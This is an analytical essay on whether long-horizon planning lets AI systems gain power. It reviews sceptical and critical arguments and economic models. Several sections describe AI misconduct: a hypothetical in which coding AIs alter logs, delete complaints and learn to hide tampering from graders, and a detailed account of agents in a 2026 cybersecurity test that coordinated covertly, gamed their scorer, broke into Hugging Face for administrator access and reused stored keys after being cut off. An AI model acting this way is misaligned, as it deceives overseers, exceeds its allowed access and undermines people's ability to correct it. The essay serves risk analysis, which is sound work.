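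Researchers could test this with factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. They would take the scores of many systems on many tests and look for a small number of underlying factors that explain why some scores rise and fall together. If one factor explained scores on long tasks as well as it explained the rest, there would be little reason to treat horizon as a separate ability. There would be evidence for a separate ability if some systems did better than their general score predicts on several unrelated sets of long tasks. The analysis would have to account for newer models' tendency to be better at almost everything, which can make distinct abilities look like one.

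The analysis would also need to correct for compounding, which can turn a slight difference in ability into a very large difference in horizon. In a version of the running-total task where models received all the words at once, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding formula, these results correspond to step reliabilities of about 99.99% and 99.81%, so the eighteenfold gap between two leading models of the same year is not enough to show a separate ability. Compounding may also explain why similar models running simulated companies end the year with very different results. Comparing error rates per step instead of total steps would show whether the gap is larger than the models' other scores would predict.

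## The case that power rests on cooperation and position, and that long plans add little

Sceptics attribute an agent's power to the people who accept its authority, the resources it controls and the knowledge it inherits from others, rather than to its intelligence or ability to plan. Many also argue that long plans would give an AI little advantage because the world is too unpredictable. The two arguments are separate, since someone could believe that authority matters more than intelligence and still think that patient planning is the best way to get it.

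### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized that he had defined intelligence as power, a problem that Legg and Hutter's definition also has. He then tried a narrower definition, skill at manipulating abstract concepts, and noticed that the most powerful people don't have the most of it. He suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height, though he gives no data.

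Patel argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. Go fits his argument, since a player never has to persuade anyone to carry out a move, but Diplomacy is an odd example because its players depend on alliances.

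Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers: smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build semiconductors and space shuttles. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the causation runs the other way: wealth pays for schooling and nutrition, which raise test scores. Luck and personality also average out across millions of people, so the national figures could correlate strongly even if nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else.

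High intelligence can even reduce a person's power. Milan's *Pfeffer on the limitations of intelligence as a path to power* quotes a 2010 book by Jeffrey Pfeffer, who studies organizations. Pfeffer warns that people known for their brilliance can become overconfident and less attentive to others' feelings, and can intimidate colleagues, which wins little lasting loyalty. An AI trained to be agreeable may not share these human failings.

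### Accumulated knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich similarly argues that humans owe their dominance as a species less to individual brainpower than to collective learning. Each generation copies useful practices from the last, adds small improvements and passes on techniques that nobody could have invented alone. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers were no less intelligent, but they had not learned the right techniques. Yudkowsky's story of clawless humans who reached the Moon fits Henrich's account as well as it fits Yudkowsky's own.

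Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to science. By their estimate, the scientific revolution increased economic output 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure a trillion-fold, although human brains are no larger than those of hunter-gatherers. In their view, the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and could build on more prior work. By contrast, the neuroscientist Jessica Cantlon argues in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* that small increases in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence over evolution. Both accounts could be right, because slightly better brains may have made collective learning possible.

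Even if Henrich is right about the past, collective learning no longer gives people a clear advantage over AI, because developers train language models on much of what people have written. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (word fragments) a year, and that future AI systems will train on about a trillion. A worker would take 500,000 years to read or hear that many, although Barak and Edelman say five million. Models still lack knowledge that people never write down, such as who trusts whom in a particular company.

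### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. The common worry is that more capable AI systems will gain more power, and that humans will lose control as a result. Researchers who expect superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about keeping capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power of capable systems by giving each one access only to what its task requires, auditing it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside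 the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

On this view, an AI that can plan ten years ahead but can only edit one company's spreadsheets has little power. But the companies that set such limits also have reasons to loosen them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that when a company requires human approval for every action, the approval tends to become a formality or the company tends to fall behind less cautious competitors. They expect market forces to help keep AI under control, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. By that reasoning, a company has as much reason to give a reliable AI wider powers as to restrict an unreliable one. Their analysis also excludes military AI, where one would expect contests over power.

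In a reply published by the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander doubts that such controls would work against a much more capable opponent. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders can identify some friends with certainty and that attackers have limited resources. Intelligence agencies can't assume either, so they also try to make sure their own employees aren't working for the enemy. Alexander expects external controls to be valuable while AI remains near human level, mainly because they give people time to find something better.

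### Authority as the object of a plan

People carry out a president's orders because the president has authority, but that person first had to become president. An agent can use a long plan to gain authority. Stalin, another of Patel's examples, spent much of the 1920s putting allies into Communist Party posts before he had undisputed control.

Trust also depends on patience. Suppose a trader earns 10 a month from honest dealing and could make 100 by cheating once, after which nobody would trade with them again. Honest dealing is worth 10/(1 − γ), where γ is the trader's monthly discount factor, so it pays better than cheating only if γ is above 0.9. Courts can replace some of that patience by punishing cheats quickly. Where they can't, an agent that relies on other people's cooperation has to value the future enough to keep it, so the cooperation itself partly depends on a long horizon.

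The forum post *Intelligence as privilege escalation* uses the term "keyholder" power for power that comes from position, such as a billionaire's ability to move money because banks recognize his password and signature. Intelligence can also provide access that nobody meant to grant, as when a hacker breaks into a system. The author thinks a sufficiently superior AI could make a very large jump in power this way, but is unsure whether any individual person has ever done so.

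The author suggests that power more often grows in proportion to the power an agent already has, which gives early leaders a large advantage. If a company grows by 5% a year, a rival that starts at a thousandth of its size and grows by 10% a year needs about 148 years to catch up. A rival that doubles every year needs about eleven. Planning could therefore overcome a poor starting position only by making growth much faster. Barak and Edelman suggest that an AI may not be able to make up for a poor start by making itself smarter, because if progress comes mainly from more computation, self-improvement will depend on acquiring resources.

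AI systems may also need less help from people than a human leader does. One reader, replying to Patel, imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model pursuing shared goals. A human leader has to bring together people with different abilities, whereas these copies could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social understanding. A commenter on the original post similarly argues that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer memories.

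Copies of an AI wouldn't solve every problem of cooperation. Different users may give them conflicting instructions, they are likely to share the same blind spots, and they all need computing power that somebody else may own. Patel also accepts that groups of AI systems could become powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and objects only to the idea that a single AI would outthink everyone.

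### The human-led firm and the all-AI firm

Barak and Edelman make the second sceptical argument in their 2022 essay. They call a goal long-term if it requires planning over long periods and dealing with great complexity and many other agents. Picking stocks to maximize next week's return is a short-term goal, while maximizing a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term one. Systems with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving cars or executing trades.

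One reader of the essay objects that scientists also pursue long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it wasn't clear that this would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives concentrate on the next quarter. The distinction is therefore clearer for goals than for occupations.

Barak and Edelman argue that by the time a dangerous long-term AI exists, people will have powerful short-term AI, so the long-term AI would have to outperform people using those systems. In their view, people would lose control only if two conditions held: some powerful AI systems have long-term goals, and in several key fields, only systems with long-term goals are powerful, so that anyone who relies on short-term systems falls far behind. They mainly dispute the second condition.

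To test this, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to increase market share, and the human can check that reasoning. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks to it, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would trust such a strategy blindly. They also doubt that it would work, because trees of moves and countermoves are much less useful in an unpredictable world than on a chessboard.

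They add that a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. This fits awkwardly with the thought experiment. A human chief executive could also adopt any long strategy that an AI can explain. The human-led firm would have to do without the strategies the AI can't explain, so the argument depends on those being worth little.

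### What chaos limits

The essay therefore relies on the idea of chaos, in which small errors grow until a forecast is worthless. If errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as accurate, and twenty days further requires about 1,000 times the accuracy. Barak and Edelman claim that economies and societies become unpredictable in a similar way, though not that they meet the formal definition of chaos. Far enough ahead, a simple rule predicts as well as a brilliant analyst. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage over medium time horizons, as in engineering. They also cite Swedish army tests on which chief executives scored lower than doctors.

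A small lead in foresight can still decide a contest. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief break in the bad weather over the English Channel that German forecasters missed, and the Normandy landings surprised the defenders. However, the Allies owed much of their lead in forecasting to having more weather observations from the Atlantic, so the example also supports the view that position matters.

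Small advantages also add up over many decisions. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even bet has an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets. An AI could benefit from this in trading or advertising, where it can make many bets and learn the results quickly. But short-term AI could give people the same edge, and a ten-year strategy is closer to a single bet. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long strategy that people can't match. That is a fair criticism of the essay's confident title, though the AI would also have to recognize the winning strategy in advance.

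The argument from chaos counts against lookahead much more than against patience or persistence. Patience can be useful without detailed forecasts. An investor who earns 5% a year and reinvests everything has more than four times the original sum after 30 years, without predicting any particular event. People can follow the same rule, so it favours AI only if people are less patient. They may be, since the chess players in Campitelli and colleagues' study took a smaller, earlier payment about half the time. Persistence becomes more valuable when forecasts fail, because the agent has to keep revising its plan while pursuing the same goal.

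### What has changed since 2022

One of the essay's premises is now dated. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had "very limited success outside specific realms such as games" or other simple settings, but by the end of 2025, AI companies were using it to teach language models office work. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

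Barak and Edelman gave two reasons to expect long tasks to be hard to learn this way. One was that the risk of a dead end compounds, as errors do in the step-by-step account of long tasks. With a 1% risk at each step, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. A language model that can already use a browser starts with a lower risk per step. The risk still compounds, but at 0.1% per step the model would get through 1,000 steps 37% of the time.

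The essay's other reason was that AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try a different move, which is impossible in the real world. Developers can reset a simulated browser too, but not a market or an election, so this obstacle remains for the long strategies that the essay is mainly about.

The essay's main example of short-term training also no longer covers all the ways developers train models. Developers trained GPT-3 to predict each token of human text separately. Barak and Edelman point out that a model trying to maximize its total score over a long passage might repeat the word "blah", accepting bad predictions at first because after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks, by contrast, can reward an early step that sets the model back but leads to success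 at the end. If developers score each task separately, though, a model still gains nothing by doing worse on one task to do better on the next.

Training on short tasks may teach skills that work over longer periods. For example, following the reasoning in military histories, business plans and political memoirs helps a model predict the next word. Skills such as breaking a problem into parts and revising a failed plan are as useful over a year as over a day.

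It is less clear why short tasks would give an AI a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman argue that such a goal will reliably emerge only if correlated with what training rewards. But almost any long-term goal could meet that condition in an AI that understands its situation, because performing well in training would help it keep the goal and pursue it later. They acknowledge in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals. Neither argument shows how often training on short tasks would produce long-term goals.

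### Whether people with AI can keep up

The essay concludes that people assisted by short-term AI could match a long-term AI. This assumes that people can get most of the benefit of AI without handing over their decisions, and chess gives reason to doubt it. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner would no longer contribute anything.

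Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but attribute the result to speed of calculation, which they consider irrelevant to most real work. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to a test in which an AI asked participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Even an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers might therefore not refute their prediction.

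Alexander accepts that some errors are unavoidable but sees no reason to think people have already reached that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that his argument concentrates on the limits of human biology, while they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. This makes their position hard to refute, because people could adopt any AI that outperforms them as another tool. It also leaves open who makes the decisions. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of a chief executive's decisions. Customers and lenders might still trust such a company more than an all-AI rival, since a person would remain legally in charge. But if a strategy takes years to show results, that person would have little basis for overruling the AI, and the two firms in the thought experiment would differ mainly in whether a person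 is legally in charge.

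## The case that an AI could gain dangerous power without a long plan

Barak and Edelman argue that long plans would add little to an AI's power, and conclude that people using AI with short planning horizons could stay in control. Some critics accept much of this argument but reject the conclusion. These critics think AI systems could take control away from people even if each system works only on its immediate task. If they are right, agents could gain dangerous power without a long planning horizon, even if they start with no position or resources.

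### Interfering with quick feedback

In a reply to the essay, one reader imagines a company that wants an AI to write good code. The AI has learned from quick feedback and understands servers and users very well, but it understands the wider business no better than a person does. The company's engineers could train it by reading its code, asking it to explain its choices and grading both without running the code. Or they could run the code and measure how much computing power it uses and what users report in the first hour. The engineers usually learn more by running the code, especially once the AI knows more than they do, so competition pushes companies toward grading by results.

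Grading by results also rewards code that only appears to work. An AI that altered logs, deleted complaints or misled users could score higher than one that reported a fault, and it wouldn't need to plan beyond the first hour.

Small cases of tampering would do little harm, but retraining the AI to stop them could make the problem worse. Suppose the company discovers some of the tampering weeks later, labels those cases as bad and retrains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within a few weeks. The company can't easily tell which, because both produce the same good record. In the second case, the AI's goals now extend weeks ahead, although the company only wanted it to do short tasks. Longer checks could repeat the process on a larger scale, until the only tampering left is the kind that people discover too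 late to correct.

The same thing could happen even if no AI changes its goals. If 5% of models have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones, the short-term models may tamper at every opportunity and get caught. A company that discards the models it catches will be left with the ones that have long-term goals.

The argument therefore doesn't require the AI to have a long horizon at first, but the AI must be patient by the most dangerous stage. Even then, it doesn't need to be better than a person at working out distant consequences, because it can use its skill at short tasks to hide the evidence.

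People lose control when many systems behave this way at once. People would depend on AI to check other AI's work, since no human could keep up with it. If the checkers have also learned to protect their own scores, they may gain more by helping hide a failure than by reporting it.

One of the essay's authors answered that a company would give each AI a separate target that people can understand, such as making a website load faster by a stated amount. It would also train the AI that tests code to find faults in the work of the AI that writes it. The critic replied that managers would then be like laypeople judging an argument between senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. The essay's other author doubted that tampering could stay hidden, and pointed out that it would hurt the employer, as it does when an employee falsifies the accounts. That gives companies a reason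 to act, but their easiest response is to retrain the AI on the cases they have noticed, which is what causes the problem. The critic put the chance of a significant problem at about 40% if developers kept using the methods of the time, and called this a wild guess.

### Handing over influence one step at a time

The tampering argument requires AI systems that misbehave. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its user asked. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens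 and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive, and one with an automated army would no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

Each handover to AI makes sense to the people who decide on it. A company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outperform a rival that waits for human approval, and a state that automates its administration may get better services for less money, so those who hold back lose ground. Fixing the problem in one area can also make it worse in another. If AI took most jobs, the government could support people with regular payments, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that none of this requires a deliberate power grab by AI, and they expect that people's loss of influence could become effectively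 irreversible.

Their evidence is mostly historical comparisons, which are inconclusive. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking figures such as labour's share of national income, which has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century. A sustained fall would be a warning, though people could also lose influence over decisions while their wages held up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, institutions would have more time to adapt.

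The argument better supports the claim that people can lose power without anyone planning it than the claim that an AI can gain power without planning. People lose influence, but no particular AI becomes dominant unless a whole economy of AI systems counts as a single agent. Human short-sightedness also contributes, because each handover brings a benefit now and reduces people's influence later. But more patience wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a far-sighted company that refused to automate might go bankrupt. Companies and governments would have to hold back together.

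### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and submit a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software.

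About 1,200 agents used this message board in less than a week, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They formed teams and developed rules, such as announcing a risky step and waiting for objections. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor organized hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents that were running out of budget agreed to risk failing their own tasks to collect information that only the others could use.

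The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject a code they hadn't obtained in the intended way. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, although the investigators didn't check these labels in detail. The scorer didn't actually read the records, so the hundreds of agents involved could have passed without the attack by submitting the codes they already had.

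Together, the agents had a large effect even though their goals didn't extend beyond a test score. The investigators describe the agents' attempts to evade security checks as "fairly myopic", since they dealt with whatever blocked the next move. The agents also tried and failed to predict when their sandboxes would reset. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

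The agents were persistent, however. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it rarely gave up on a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. This doesn't prove that persistence caused the attack, because those agents also had more time to find the board. But the incident is poor evidence that an agent with a short horizon in every sense could carry out a similar attack.

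The incident also supports the first part of the tampering argument. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for getting around their tasks' intended limits, and that such attempts became more common over one training run. The investigators found little sign of the next part, in which an AI learns to avoid being found out later. The agents reasoned openly about deceiving the automated scorer but seldom about deceiving people. The investigators relied on AI to read most of the records, so they may have missed subtler cases.

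### Whether power gained this way lasts

Defenders of planning can reply that keeping control is harder than taking it. Once people notice an intrusion, they will try to end it, and an agent that hasn't prepared for this will probably lose what it gained. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by then all eleven main coordinators identified in METR's analysis were gone. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of them mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

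Events inside OpenAI during an earlier run of the same test fit the reply less well. Agents had administrator access to the software server from 26 June to 4 July. A security alert on 27 June led staff to investigate, but they decided not to stop the test. The agents then crashed the server with heavy traffic, although agents that wanted to keep control would have used it more sparingly. They lost their access only when the crash led staff to discover the intrusion and take the server offline.

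Even so, some of what the agents had built came back. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July, which erased the messages, but by 8 July newly launched agents had started communicating again. They didn't need a plan for this, because training had given them similar habits. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Staff revoked that access the next day. The earlier agents had probably stored the keys for their own use, so the later ones may have benefited without anyone intending it. Shared notes and common training can thus make a group more persistent than any of its members.

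None of this gave the agents lasting control, because OpenAI owned the computers and could shut everything down. Before the incident, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* had studied agents used inside four leading AI companies. It concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents working without permission, but couldn't make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. One of the investigators of the July incident expects that more capable agents will be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. Such a group would have to stay hidden for months, which requires patience that the July agents lacked.

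Gradual disempowerment is harder to dismiss in this way, because competition could keep people out of power without any AI planning it. A company that took decisions back from AI would fall behind those that didn't. Some harms also don't depend on keeping power. Agents that destroyed a hospital's records or released a dangerous pathogen would have done lasting damage even if they lost control an hour later.

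Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and colleagues (2025) that helps separate seizing power from holding it. The scheme grades a loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. A severe loss that people can easily interrupt is "bounded", and one that they can't is "strict". By this standard, the July incident was at most a bounded loss of control.

The most informative test of whether agents hold power would be a serious attempt to end a known intrusion. The access that agents had in late June lasted eight days, but for most of that time nobody was trying to remove it, so its length is weak evidence of their ability to keep it. Agents would hold power if they still had access after staff had ended their runs, changed every key and replaced the model. To attribute this to planning, investigators would also need evidence that the agents had prepared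 for the attempt to remove them, for example by giving up an immediate gain to avoid attention. In the gradual case, the equivalent would be an organization that tries to take decisions back from AI and finds that it can't do so and survive.

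## Whether looking further ahead wins: mathematical models, board games and forecasts

In a mathematical model, two agents can both reason perfectly and differ only in their patience. Writers on AI risk such as Carlsmith and Cohen don't measure how much that difference matters in a contest, but economists have calculated it several times. In three of their best-known models, the more patient agent ends up with most of what is at stake.

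### Bargaining, reputation and saving

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, imagined two players who have to agree on how to divide a pie. Player 1 proposes a split. Player 2 either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counter-proposal, and they take turns until someone accepts. Waiting is costly because a share that arrives one round later is worth only δ₁ times as much to player 1, and δ₂ times as much to player 2. (Economists usually write δ for the discount factor that AI researchers call γ.)

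Let x be the share that player 1 gets when proposing, and y the share that player 2 gets when proposing. Player 1 should offer just enough that player 2 gains nothing by waiting, so 1 − x = δ₂y. Player 2 reasons the same way, so 1 − y = δ₁x. Combining the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.99 and player 2 has one of 0.90, player 1 gets 0.10/0.109, or about 92% of the pie. If the impatient player proposes first, the patient one still gets about 91%. They agree in the first round, so the patient player never has to wait.

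The result depends on relative patience. If both players became ten times as patient, with discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99, the more patient one would still get 91%. Two players who both have a factor of 0.99 split the pie almost evenly, which fits Hobbes's view that equal powers cancel out. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for each round of delay. The player with the lower cost then gets the whole pie when proposing first, however small the difference.

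Real people don't bargain quite as the model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. Players tended to refuse lopsided offers, which limits what a patient opponent can extract. The model also leaves out other sources of power, such as taking the pie by force or finding somebody else to bargain with, and in the model each player knows how patient the other is.

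Patient players can also benefit from reputation. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but can see all earlier play. The long-lived player would like to commit to a strategy in advance but can't make a binding promise. They proved that if opponents think there is even a small chance that the player will always follow that strategy, a sufficiently patient player can do almost as well as if the promise were binding.

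In one hypothetical case, a firm serves one new customer a month. Careful work loses the firm 1 a month for the 20 months it takes to build customers' trust, then earns 2 a month. Careless work earns nothing. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the firm values careful work at about −0.6 a month on average, so it does better by being careless. With a factor of 0.99, careful work is worth about 1.5 a month. The patient firm gets customers to trust it, and no single customer has a reason to hold out for better terms.

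This advantage depends on the opponents being short-lived. Folk theorems in game theory show that when two patient players meet repeatedly, many outcomes can be stable, including ones that favour either side. Patience on both sides makes lasting cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

The third model concerns wealth. In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would eventually own all the capital in an economy. Becker (1980) proved this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. Even a small difference in patience is enough. Suppose the more patient households have an annual discount factor of 0.96 and the others have one of 0.95. The more patient households keep saving as long as the interest rate is above about 4.2%, and their saving pushes the rate down to that level. The others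 would need a rate of about 5.3% to keep their wealth constant, so they gradually spend it until they own nothing and live on their wages.

Small changes to the model can prevent this. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, added new people who arrive without wealth. In some versions of their economy, less patient people also keep some capital in the long run, and a government can cause this with public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital. Becker's result also assumes that no household is large enough to affect prices, which is hard to reconcile with an outcome in which a few households may own everything.

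These models support the claim that patience can be enough for dominance, given ordinary means. They don't show that deep lookahead is enough, because every player in them can already reason about the future without error. They also assume that nobody can rob the saver or invade the firm. In a less orderly setting, a patient agent might lose its investment before it pays off.

### When a patient agent has reason to seek power

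Patience also affects whether power is worth seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by imagining many possible goals, each expressed as a set of rewards for different states of the world, and asking how well an ideal agent could do on average. The power of an agent in state s is

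POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V\* is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would earn from there, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Each additional state increases the agent's power by less than the previous one did.

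Turner and colleagues then proved that, under certain conditions, optimal agents tend to keep their options open. One theorem concerns a fork where the right branch offers a copy of everything on the left branch, plus something more. Across all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states, going right is optimal at least as often as going left. This holds at every discount factor, but few environments are symmetrical enough for it to apply. A second theorem applies much more widely and implies that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown leaves them with only one state. However, it covers only the limiting case of γ = 1, in which an agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.

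Below that limit, the agent has to weigh the benefit of having more options against the reward it gives up to reach them. Suppose it can get a reward of 0.5 per step where it is, or spend ten steps getting nothing to reach a place where it can choose the best of three rewards, which will be 0.75 per step on average. Staying is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and the detour is worth 0.75γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). The detour is better only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 2/3, so γ must be above about 0.96, an effective horizon of about 25 steps. A detour of a hundred steps would need a γ of about 0.996, or an effective horizon of nearly 250 steps.

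Intelligence can replace some of this patience, but how much depends on how the agent uses it. Discovering more options helps only a little. Even if unlimited choice raised the expected reward to 1, the ten-step detour would still be worth taking only at a γ above 0.93. Finding a shortcut helps more, because a two-step detour to the original three options is worth taking at any γ above 0.82. This matches Carlsmith's point that an AI able to take over quickly would need less patience.

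Simulations in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) showed a similar threshold for gathering information. The simulations compared agents that planned only for reward with agents that also valued reducing their uncertainty. On a diagnosis task and a task of choosing between options with unknown payoffs, the two kinds behaved alike at γ = 0.9, because neither looked far enough ahead for extra information to improve their results. At γ = 0.99, the agents that valued information had success rates 7 percentage points higher on the first task and 22 points higher on the second.

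Turner and colleagues' theorems are much less informative about the AI systems that companies train. They cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and the researchers note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Developers also choose rewards deliberately instead of shuffling them. The theorems don't include rivals, so they cover an agent's range of options but not its ability to prevail against opposition. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it.

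In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that we learn little about how any particular agent will behave by shuffling rewards. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, whatever its shuffled versions would do. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents should want to enter Dreamland because it has so many states. If they would, developers have an easy way to contain them. If they wouldn't, because the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents want.

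Thorstad's other main objection is that an AI might value having options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity. Similarly, most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that such results are more likely to predict what agents do if the agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

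### When planning further ahead makes things worse

An agent with a poor understanding of its environment can do better by planning less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors that researchers usually treat as one. The first, fixed at 0.99, defines what counts as success, and the second is the one the agent uses to plan. An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked should also plan with 0.99.

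Jiang and colleagues tested agents that had to learn from limited data. They generated 1,000 small random environments, each with ten states and two possible actions. An agent saw between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, estimated how the environment worked, and chose the policy that looked best under that estimate. With little data, agents often did better by planning with a discount factor below 0.99, even though the researchers evaluated them at 0.99. The best discount factor for planning rose as the agents got more data.

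The explanation is overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, so if it knows the rewards, errors about what happens afterwards don't affect its choice. As γ increases, more policies could be the best, and the agent is more likely to pick one that only looks good because of errors in its model. Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting loss. One part of the limit shrinks as γ approaches 0.99, while the part that comes from errors in the model grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². Extending the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore makes the second part at least a hundred times larger, while collecting four times as much data only halves it. These are worst-case figures, and typical losses are smaller.

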